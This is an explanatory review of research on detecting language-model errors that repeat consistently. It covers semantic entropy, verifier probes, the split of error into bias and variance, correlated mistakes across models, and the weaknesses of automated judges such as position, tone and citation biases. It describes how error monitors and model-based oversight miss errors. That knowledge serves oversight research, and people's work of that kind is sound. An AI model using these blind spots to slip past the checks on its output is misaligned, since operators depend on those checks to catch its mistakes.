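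Darshan and colleagues (2026) examine the circularity in *The Detectability Gap*. They asked four models each question three times and grouped the wrong answers by whether at least two of the three matched, a much looser standard than 16 out of 16. A simple disagreement score had an AUROC 0.35 to 0.46 lower when the answers matched. But that score was almost perfectly correlated with the statistic used to define the groups, so they treat this result as a description of the detector.

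They then kept the groups fixed and changed the score. When they compared the wording of the full responses instead of the extracted answers, the gap shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29. When they measured similarity in meaning, the gap was 0.08 to 0.26. These scores still come from comparing several responses, so they aren't fully independent of the grouping either.

The strictest test used only one response at a time. Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, generate text by filling in masked words over many steps, so a classifier could use the step at which each answer word became fixed and the model's confidence at that step. On LLaDA, the gap was still about 0.09 to 0.12 on all three datasets. On Dream, the gap was in the same direction but statistically significant on only one dataset. The classifier's AUROC on the repeated errors was between 0.60 and 0.79 across the two models, similar to that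 of the probes in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Repeated errors therefore seem harder to detect, but by much less than the raw results for semantic entropy suggest.

LLaDA's average confidence was no help at all. On TriviaQA it was 95.1% for right answers and 95.0% for wrong ones.

### A probe on a second model

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to have a second model, the *verifier*, read the first model's answer. The verifier doesn't answer the question or give an opinion. A program feeds it the question and the answer, records its internal activations, and passes them to a probe that has learned from labelled examples. The final score blends the two probes:

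$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{verifier}}$$

The researchers choose the weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, using separate labelled data. The method needs only one pass through the verifier, while methods that compare sampled answers from two models need 10 to 20 extra generations for each question.

It raised the AUROC on repeated errors in every setting. The gain was 0.01 to 0.08 for probes tested on the dataset they were trained on and 0.05 to 0.10 for probes tested on the other dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

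Suppose all 60 of the insurer's weekly errors are repeated, and the insurer sets the alarm so that it wrongly flags 5% of the 440 correct decisions, or 22 claims. If the scores for right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width, the alarm catches about 19 errors at an AUROC of 0.79 and about 28 at 0.87. Even at 0.87, if reviewers fix every error the alarm catches, about 32 remain, which is 6.4% of claims and above the 4% tolerance.

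The idea behind the method is that different models seldom share repeated errors. The 9.6% overlap mentioned earlier, between Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 70B, comes from Tan and colleagues' preprint. The published version instead compares Qwen2.5-7B with five other models. These models consistently gave the same wrong answer on 5.4% to 14.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on TriviaQA and 13.3% to 28.7% on SciQ.

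A low overlap isn't enough to make a model a good verifier, though. Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest overlap on SciQ but raised the AUROC only from 0.825 to 0.836. Llama 3.1 70B, with a slightly higher overlap, raised it to 0.879, presumably because the larger model is better at answering science questions.

In the same preprint, the verifier's probe alone scored 0.874 with Llama 3.1 70B as the verifier, so the original model's probe added almost nothing. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best weight was $\lambda = 1$, which ignores the original model's probe. This could help operators who use a commercial model and can't see its activations. They could run a large open model as the verifier, but they would still need labelled errors to train the probe.

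### When ten answers have one meaning

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested detectors that need only the text and sometimes the token probabilities that a commercial model's interface provides. The researchers work at the bank BNY, and their seven datasets include finance questions, summaries of financial texts and handwritten cheques. They normally sampled ten answers per query and used GPT-4.1 to judge which answers contained fabricated or incorrect claims.

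Among the queries with such errors, the share whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of deliberately ambiguous questions, to 99% on the financial summaries. Standard semantic entropy is zero for the queries with a single group.

The 99% probably includes summaries in which the model made different mistakes on different runs, which are not repeated errors in the strict sense. Pawar and colleagues group answers by the similarity of their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's overall meaning, rather than by whether they entail each other. Two long summaries that differ in one revenue figure can have nearly identical embeddings. Misreading a digit on a cheque also changes the amount but hardly changes the embedding. A finer grouping might have separated the summaries with different mistakes.

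Token probabilities can reveal some errors that sampling misses. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to the wrong year and 10% to the right one. There is about a one-in-three chance that ten samples will all give the wrong year, but the probabilities will still show that the model had an alternative. If the wrong year has a probability of 99.99%, the probabilities will show almost no sign of an alternative either.

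Pawar and colleagues' main token-based score, *TopK*, adds two parts together:

$$\text{TopK} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i + \operatorname{Var}(\bar\ell_1,\ldots,\bar\ell_N)$$

$H_i$ is the entropy over the most likely candidates for each token, averaged over response $i$, and $\bar\ell_i$ is the average log-probability of the tokens the model chose. If a model assigns similar probabilities to two years, the entropy at that token is high and raises $H_i$, even if the model picks the same year every time.

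When all the samples had the same meaning, the median TopK score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of those wrong answers scored below the median right answer. A useless score would put 50% of them there, so TopK was quite informative on some datasets and worthless on others. An alarm set at that median would also flag half of the unanimous right answers. Raising the threshold enough for reviewers to tolerate the false alarms would make it miss many more errors.

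### Results with GPT-5.4

The newest model in the study was GPT-5.4. Pawar and colleagues tried 13 detectors on it:

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | TopK | Best of the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Questions about a given passage | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
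| Questions about long documents | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

These AUROCs cover all wrong answers, whether or not the model repeated them. Semantic entropy was no better than guessing on four of the seven datasets, far below its average AUROC of 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. The questions and the method of grouping answers also differed, so the newer model may not be the only reason for the gap.

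GPT-5.4's interface returned only one candidate for each token. With one candidate, $H_i$ is zero, and TopK reduces to how much the average log-probability varies between responses. If a model repeats the same answer word for word ten times, that average should hardly vary. TopK's good results on GPT-5.4 may therefore come largely from differences in wording, which is another form of disagreement. More candidates might help. With GPT-4.1-mini, going from one candidate to three raised TopK's AUROC on the finance and law questions from 0.62 to 0.72.

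The best score on the financial summaries, 0.75, came from a version of semantic entropy that uses the exact degree of similarity between responses instead of sorting them into groups. The standard version scored 0.49. This supports the suspicion that grouping had hidden real differences between the summaries. But the same measure scored only 0.47 with GPT-4.1-mini, so an operator couldn't rely on it without testing it on the model in use.

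Pawar and colleagues also trained classifiers on both signals together. The most consistent type, called *Stacked*, had the best AUROC or tied for it in 11 of 26 combinations of models and datasets, and came within 0.05 of the best in 20. They recommend it to operators who have labelled examples from their own use. For those who don't, they suggest TopK or CoCoA. CoCoA multiplies the improbability of an answer by how much it differs from the other samples. Both still need representative labelled data to set the alarm threshold.

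The exact rankings of the detectors mean little, because the datasets had only 30 to 200 examples each and, in the main comparison, the leading detector's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other detector's on every dataset.

### Making the answers vary more

An operator could try to make unanimous answers vary by raising the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choices are. In Pawar and colleagues' tests, raising it from 0.5 to 1.2 improved the Stacked classifier's average AUROC from 0.63 to 0.71 on questions that combine several facts, but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.46 on ambiguous questions. More randomness also makes right answers vary, which produces false alarms. Taking more samples didn't reliably help either.

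A detector can also reword the question and check whether the answer changes. *Rethinking Hallucinations (2026)* separates errors that change with the wording from *persistent errors*, which don't. It describes two versions of Llama 3 8B that made the same error on a medical question. The version trained to follow instructions kept giving the same wrong answer. A benchmark that asks each question once would treat the two errors as identical, but rewording could expose only an error that changes with the wording.

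Persistent errors may also do a different kind of harm, because they spread the same misinformation to everyone who asks. The harm from an answer that changes with the wording is that it hides the model's uncertainty.

### Fabrications that follow an earlier one

In a long answer, one made-up fact can lead to others. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had small open models from the Qwen3 family write about 401 topics and used Claude with web search to check whether each claim was supported. In Qwen3-8B answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, 50% of the claims right after an unsupported one were also unsupported, compared with 29% of those right after a supported one.

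Chakrabarti then scored the unsupported claims with a version of semantic entropy. For each claim, a program took 25 answers that the same model had given to the same prompt and sorted them by whether they entailed the claim, contradicted it or were neutral. The score was the entropy over those three groups. On four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the average score was 28% to 34% lower for fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than for those that began a run. Fabrications that followed another were nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858).

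For Qwen3-8B, the average fell from 0.255 to 0.167, which is about what the formula gives when 24 of the 25 answers are in one group and one is in another.

A low score here doesn't necessarily mean that the model repeats the error. Suppose an answer wrongly says that a chemist studied in Vienna and then invents a supervisor there. The other 25 answers may never mention Vienna, so they neither support nor contradict the claim about the supervisor, and the entropy is zero. The detector misses a fabrication that occurred only once, which is the kind of arbitrary error that semantic entropy is meant to catch. Farquhar and colleagues avoid much of this problem in long texts by turning each claim into questions and putting them directly to the model.

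Chakrabarti's comparison also omits the scores for true claims. If true claims scored even lower than the follow-on fabrications, the detector could still separate the two despite the drop. Chakrabarti doesn't claim to have compared detectors directly, and no person checked a sample of Claude's labels.

The paper's explanation for the drop compares each model with a stronger one, usually a larger member of the same family. For each possible next token $x$, it computes

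$$\delta(x) = \log p_{\text{model}}(x) - \log p_{\text{stronger}}(x)$$

Chakrabarti calls the average of $\delta$ "bias" and its variance across the candidate tokens "risk". These differ from the bias and variance in earlier sections, which measured errors against the correct answer and variation between repeated runs. If both models give "aluminium" a 99% probability and agree on every other candidate, $\delta$ is zero for every token, so Chakrabarti's bias and risk are both zero even though the answer is wrong.

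When a fabrication began, the smaller model's uncertainty about its next token rose sharply, but half of that rise disappeared in less than one token, whereas the spread of $\delta$ took three to five tokens to fall by half. A detector that relies on the model's own probabilities therefore gets only a brief signal, which could easily be lost when averaged over a long answer. Chakrabarti concludes that detectors without access to a model's internals need an outside reference.

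## Experiments on how much model error is consistent and where it comes from

A detector that relies on disagreement can catch only errors that vary from run to run. Researchers have measured how much of models' error varies and how much stays constant, and the results depend heavily on the task, the model and the measurement method.

### Variance as a share of total error

Hägele and colleagues, whose split of error into bias and variance appeared earlier, add up the variance over all questions and divide it by the total error:

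$$\text{variance share} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i (\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i)}$$

They call this "error-incoherence". It is 0 if every error is the same on every run, and it approaches 1 as errors become purely random. The formula needs a distance-based measure of error. The right-or-wrong measure from the table of ten runs doesn't work because its variance sometimes reduces the error.

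Programming tasks give the simplest example. Suppose an AI agent attempts the same task 30 times, and four unit tests (small automatic checks) judge each attempt. If the agent passes a test in a share $p$ of its runs, the error on that test is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$:

| Unit test | Passes in 30 runs | Error | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
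| B | 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| C | 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.60 | 1.26 | 0.34 |

Variance accounts for 0.34/1.60, or 21%, of the error. The other 79% is bias, but not all of it is repeated error in the strict sense, because half of the error on test C counts as bias even though the agent passes that test half the time. Of the 48 failures in the example, 30 (63%) come from test D, which the agent always fails.

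### Longer and harder tasks

Hägele and colleagues measured the variance share for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options each), MMLU (a general-knowledge test), and SWE-bench (in which an agent has to fix real software bugs). On all of the tasks, the variance share rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions.

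When Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter runs on the same GPQA question, the longer ones had a much higher variance share and about the same accuracy. Comparing runs on the same question controls for difficulty, which could otherwise explain the pattern because models reason longer on harder questions. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4.

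As Qwen3 models grew, the share of their error due to variance fell on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Averaging answers from several o4-mini runs reduced the variance in proportion to the number of runs but did not change the bias. A majority vote would do much the same for the insurer.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably be inconsistent, more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. That would help operators who rely on disagreement between answers to catch errors. But on the multiple-choice tests, the researchers also changed the worked examples in the prompt between runs, so some of the variance might not appear if an operator repeated the same prompt. Bias also grew in absolute terms as reasoning got longer, though more slowly than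 variance, so the harder questions had more consistent error as well as more inconsistent error.

### Kinne's objection

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects that the study measures whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether they match reality. Kinne quotes the researchers' statement that measuring bias and variance rigorously requires "well-defined targets", and argues that such targets are missing from the open-ended, changing work where organisations most need oversight. In that work, a model could pass every check while its answers gradually moved away from the truth, which Kinne calls "epistemic drift". Kinne accepts that the variance finding is valuable but rejects the policy conclusion.

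The objection is too strong for the benchmarks, because the bias term does compare the model's usual answer with the correct one. A model that always gave the same wrong answer would have a variance share of zero and a very high error. (The calculation assumes that the benchmark's labels are right.)

Kinne has a good point outside the benchmarks. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with well-defined targets because bias is undefined without one. When they removed the answer options from a set of questions about AI safety, they could report only how much the answers' embeddings varied. Similarly, an operator without labels can measure how much a model's answers vary, but not their bias.

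Kinne doesn't measure how common epistemic drift is. The closest evidence in the article is a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices, in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation and recalled devices disproportionately lacked clinical trials. This is a reason to test devices on patients before launch, but devices can be recalled for many reasons besides a consistent error.

### A share and a count

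Hägele and colleagues' results may seem to conflict with those of Tan and colleagues, who found that repeated errors persist as models grow. But one study measures a share and the other a count, and they used different kinds of task. An invented example, with errors per 1,000 questions, shows how both can be right:

| Questions | Model | Consistent errors | Varying errors | Varying share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
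| Short, factual | Small | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Short, factual | Large | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Long, hard | Small | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| Long, hard | Large | 150 | 250 | 63% |

On factual questions, the larger model makes as many consistent errors as the smaller one. On hard questions, most of the larger model's errors vary, but it still makes more consistent errors than it does on factual questions. An operator who knew only that the varying share had risen to 63% might wrongly conclude that consistent errors had become a minor problem.

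The two studies found similar trends on short questions. By Tan and colleagues' counts, repeated errors made up 5% of the smallest Llama model's wrong trivia answers and 32% of the largest one's, which fits the falling share of error due to variance on easy MMLU questions. Their datasets contained no long, hard problems like those on which variance grew.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that Qwen3's errors were more alike but much rarer when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Althoubi switched this reasoning on and off and drew eight answers to each problem. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons (five benchmarks at two model sizes). For the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77%. But the share of problems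 on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes errors more alike and the finding that longer reasoning goes with more variance can both hold. Althoubi looks only at wrong answers, whereas variance also includes switches between right and wrong. If a model gives the right answer in half its runs and the same wrong answer in the other half, its errors always match, but its variance share is 50%. Althoubi also compares reasoning with no reasoning, not long reasoning with short.

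### How often wrong answers repeat

Some studies indicate more directly what a disagreement alert would miss. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to the same question, which students on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. In 77% of GPT-4.1's sets on GPQA, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement sets. The majority was wrong in 52% of all GPT-4.1's GPQA sets, so roughly seven in ten wrong majority answers came with high agreement.

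The same model was much less consistent on AIME, a mathematics competition where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Its majority answer was wrong 83% of the time, but on average only 46% of its answers agreed, compared with 89% on GPQA. GPQA questions have only four options, which makes agreement easier, and Ding found that some of the agreement came from the position of the options. The students didn't record which version of GPT-4.1 they used, though Ding got similar agreement and accuracy in a small rerun with a known version.

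Repeated errors are also common in image tasks, where two wrong answers are less likely to match by chance. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had models follow a path through a picture and list eight colours in order. When two runs both failed on the same picture, they gave the same wrong list in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026), when a small model misread the same screen text twice, the two misreadings were identical 98.9% of the time, compared with 45.6% in a simulation with independent errors.

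Rewording the question often doesn't change a consistently wrong answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) classed 5.2% of 23,170 observations as consistent but wrong. In 78% of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three versions of the question.

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, pairs each question with two different sets of documents. Agents were 3.0 to 10.7 times as likely to get a question wrong with one set if they had got it wrong with the other than if they had got it right. The paper concludes that false beliefs cause the overwhelming majority of errors, but differences in difficulty between questions could produce the same ratios. If an agent guessed on a tenth of the questions, with a 50% chance of being wrong, and had a 1% chance of error on the rest, its ratio would be about 12 without any consistent false belief. Distinguishing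 false beliefs from differences in difficulty would require comparing the wrong answers given with each set.

### Consistent falsehoods in training data

A model may repeat an error because the error recurs in its training data. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small language models from scratch on mathematics problems with equal numbers of correct and false solutions. In some runs, the false solutions contained random mistakes. In others, they all followed one false rule, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ to $ab+c$. In still others, each false solution followed one of several such rules, picked at random.

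The original version, from March 2026, argued that models prefer the truth unless the falsehoods form a simple, coherent system. It relied on *pair accuracy*, which is how often a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one false solution. For models with 3.5 million parameters, the results were:

| False rules | Pair accuracy | Correct solution's share of probability |
|---|---|---|
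| 1 | 47% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 38.7% |

The last column is why Krestnikov has since withdrawn the claim that more complex falsehoods strengthen the preference for truth. It compares the correct solution with all the possible false ones together, and it doesn't rise. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a 50% probability and splits the rest evenly among ten false ones. The correct solution beats any single false one by 50% to 5%, so pair accuracy is perfect, yet the model still produces a false solution half the time. (Shares below 50% don't prove a preference for falsehood, because models this small also struggle with the arithmetic.)

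The November revision retains a more modest finding. When the mistakes were random, models with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected from its frequency in the data. When the false solutions followed a single rule, the correct one usually had no advantage at any model size up to 3 billion parameters, although one differently constructed rule was an exception. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the models preferred it in 72% of pairs, and when it supplied 80%, they preferred it in 90%.

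This suggests how a widespread misconception could become an error that a model repeats, especially if the misconception appears in the training data more often than its correction. However, Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, and mathematics with invented rules is much more orderly than text from the web.

There is little evidence from commercial models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model repeated its original mistake in all three extra answers for four of nine errors, and Claude Sonnet did so for two of eight. One of these repeated mistakes was a wrong origin for the ambulance. Such errors look like misconceptions from the training data, but repetition alone can't confirm that.

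### Training that rewards confident answers

Developers tune a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text, to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an error as confident if the model gave the words in its wrong answer an average probability of at least 95%. The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each and the tuned versions made 560 to 2,061, a 10- to 35-fold increase. The researchers then had the tuned models answer each of these questions ten more times, and 68% of the confident errors were identical every time.

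Confident errors still made up only about 5% to 16% of the tuned models' wrong answers, so it is surprising that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 on the base models to 0.51 on the tuned ones. Such a large fall would make sense if many less confident errors also repeated, or if the test on tuned models concentrated on confident errors.

Huang and colleagues trace much of the increase to preference training, which widens the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers. The standard method sets no upper limit on that gap, even when the model has little knowledge to support the preferred answer. When they limited the gap while training Mistral-7B, confident errors fell by up to 35% compared with the standard method. This experiment is better evidence of a cause than the comparison between tuned and base models, because tuning changes many things at once. The chat format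 explains some of the increase, but in three pairs of models tested without it, the tuned version still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base version.

Confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, where popular misconceptions are less likely. Tuning may therefore turn a guess into a repeated error even when the training data did not contain that error.

### Models that agree with their own grading

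Developers often have a model check its own work, which seems to favour models that apply the same standards when writing and grading. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured this consistency in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one of their 12 tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then answers it. They adjusted the scores so that 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

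They then measured how often each model reproduced medical mistakes from a catalogue that physicians had validated. Across 440 combinations of model and medical concept, higher agreement was associated with more mistakes, even after they adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions. The coefficient was 1.116, so a model scoring 0.1 higher on agreement had about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. A 30% chance, for example, would rise to about 32%.

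The 440 combinations provide much less evidence than their number suggests, because the link between self-agreement and mistakes holds only when comparing different models. A given model was not noticeably more prone to mistakes on concepts where its answers agreed with each other more (coefficient 0.147, p = 0.66). The comparison therefore rests mainly on ten models, four of them from OpenAI. With only ten models, two unrelated measures would have a correlation above 0.63 or below −0.63 about one time in 20. When Mancoridis and Hitzig accounted for results from the same model being related, the p-value rose from below one in a million to 0.036.

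The ten models also differ in many ways besides self-agreement. Some may be more inclined to say "yes", which would raise their agreement scores and might also make them accept a flawed medical answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig say more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency. The link also weakened substantially when they left out a test of whether a model will endorse a correct answer with incomplete reasoning.

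A correlation like this is a reason not to treat self-agreement as a sign of safety when choosing between models. It can't show that making a model more consistent would cause more mistakes, and the result within single models doesn't help operators decide which of a model's answers to check.

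## Experiments on checking one model with another

A model's agreement with itself is weak evidence that it is right, so an operator can compare its answers with a different model's. If the insurer's claims model approves every shed claim and a second model rejects them, the disagreement exposes an error that repeated runs of the first model would not. But the comparison won't reveal the error if the second model also approves the claims.

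### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two multiple-choice leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option:

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
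| Same wrong option, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong option if models picked at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

When two models both got a question wrong, coming from the same company raised the rate at which they gave the same wrong answer by about seven percentage points on Hugging Face and two on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, which could be checked only on Hugging Face, added about eight points. On Helm, accuracy mattered more. The regression predicts that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. The same link with accuracy appeared when 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions.

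These figures are much higher than the overlap of 5% to 14% that Tan and colleagues found on trivia questions, mainly because the two studies use different denominators. Tan and colleagues divided by all of one model's repeated errors, including those on questions that the other model got right. Their questions also were not multiple choice, so two wrong answers were less likely to match by chance.

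Simple agreement rates can mislead, because two accurate models agree mostly by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for this with a measure they call CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would pick the same wrong option on $0.2 \times 0.2 / 3$, or 1.3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 79%, CAPA is 0.39. Independent models score 0 and identical ones can reach 1. (The full version uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options, not just its final choice.)

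Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two benchmarks, and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. CAPA tended to be higher among more accurate models. An operator therefore has less reason to expect that better models will also be better checks on each other.

### Hard questions as an explanation

Two models can fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Suppose half of all questions are easy and neither model misses any of them, but each gets a random 20% of the hard half wrong. Each model is then wrong on 10% of all questions, and both are wrong on 2%. That is twice the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall error rates, even though neither model's mistakes influence the other's.

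*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a model that estimates the difficulty of each question and answer option. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this paper and the study by Kim and colleagues, so he is partly revising his own result.

A second experiment in the same paper makes the reanalysis less conclusive. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, the models looked unrelated, because any question that all of them missed counted as hard. The correlation among them reappeared when Jo and colleagues added more varied models. The adjustment can therefore hide real overlap if the models in the dataset are too alike, and Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right for Helm.

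A second model can miss an error because it shares the first model's misconception or because the question is hard. The cause hardly matters to an operator deciding whether to trust the second model, since it misses the error in both cases. The cause matters more when choosing a replacement, because a model with different training might avoid the misconception but would probably still struggle with a hard question.

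### Overlap among current models

The newest evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, who had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time on the RewardBench benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two such judges are each wrong 8% of the time, that correlation implies that each repeats about 60% of the other's mistakes, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

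Hossain and colleagues convert correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

so the three leading judges carry as much statistical information as 1.4 independent ones. Ten less accurate judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5.

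Choosing a model from another developer made little difference. On RewardBench, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Adjusting for difficulty didn't change the result there either, but Hossain and colleagues estimated difficulty from the small models' errors, which may not show what is hard for the leading ones.

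The errors of the leading and small models had little correlation (0.07), but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. A vote among six leading and five small models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Adding a weaker model can therefore add independence, but its own mistakes may outweigh that benefit.

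*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so an operator who sent a lawyer every question on which the models disagreed would miss very few errors. The lawyer would probably have a great many questions to read.

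A wrong answer key could make several correct models all seem to make the same mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked this for rough numerical estimates. An audit marked 5.5% of the reference answers as doubtful, but removing those items changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%.

### Judges that repeat their verdicts

Many operators use a second model as an automated judge and test it by having it judge the same cases again. This measures *reliability*, or whether the judge gives the same verdicts each time, but not *validity*, or whether those verdicts are right.

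In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. Qwen 3 8B had the highest score for repeating its own verdicts, 0.992 out of 1. But when it judged each pair of answers in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and favoured one position about 62% of the time.

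Position bias is a constant error that an operator can find without labels, because swapping two answers can't change which is better. A judge model can pass this swap test and still be inaccurate. GPT-4o favoured one position only about 55% of the time, but on JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct verdicts, its Cohen's kappa was 0.31, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88.

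Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement with human labels looks too good. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 85% agreement but a kappa of 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance, but chance can't explain all of it, since 85% agreement on three equally likely verdicts would give a kappa of about 0.77. The rest probably comes from ties, which they leave out of the raw agreement figure.

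Other common statistics can also measure something other than the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) computed a standard coefficient of internal consistency and got 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts, so the coefficient evidently measured the answers under review. Even agreement with trusted labels needs a baseline, because in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), judges that ignored the quality they were supposed to assess still matched 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

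### Tone, length and confident wording

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) separate bias from ordinary inconsistency. They ask a judge to compare two answers, repeat the question unchanged, and then ask it with an irrelevant cue added. They measure bias as the share of verdicts that change with the cue minus the share that change on a plain repeat. If the cue changes 12 verdicts in 100 and a repeat changes 4, the bias is 8 percentage points.

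By this measure, position bias has nearly disappeared from current judges. It was at most 6 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. Reactions to emotional tone and to citations have not weakened.

*Typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, showed the sharpest contrast between reliability and validity. Six of the eight in the study repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts. When GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not account for the whole drop.

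An added citation shows why the direction of a bias matters. The typed models tended to reject answers with invented references. Their typical accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the reference was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. A benchmark that attaches citations only to bad answers would make this bias look like good judgment. (Distrusting a fake citation may indeed be sensible, and the study didn't include real ones.)

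Evidence is mixed on whether judge models prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between length and verdict in all 21 judges. But a correlation across ordinary answers is an indirect test, because longer answers can also be more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers without improving them. Three judges preferred the padded version (+0.24 to +0.44, where 0 means no preference), while Claude slightly preferred the original (−0.12). In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, all five judges from 2026 were biased against padding, even when the padded answer was the better one. An operator who adjusts a current judge to offset a preference for long answers could therefore make it worse.

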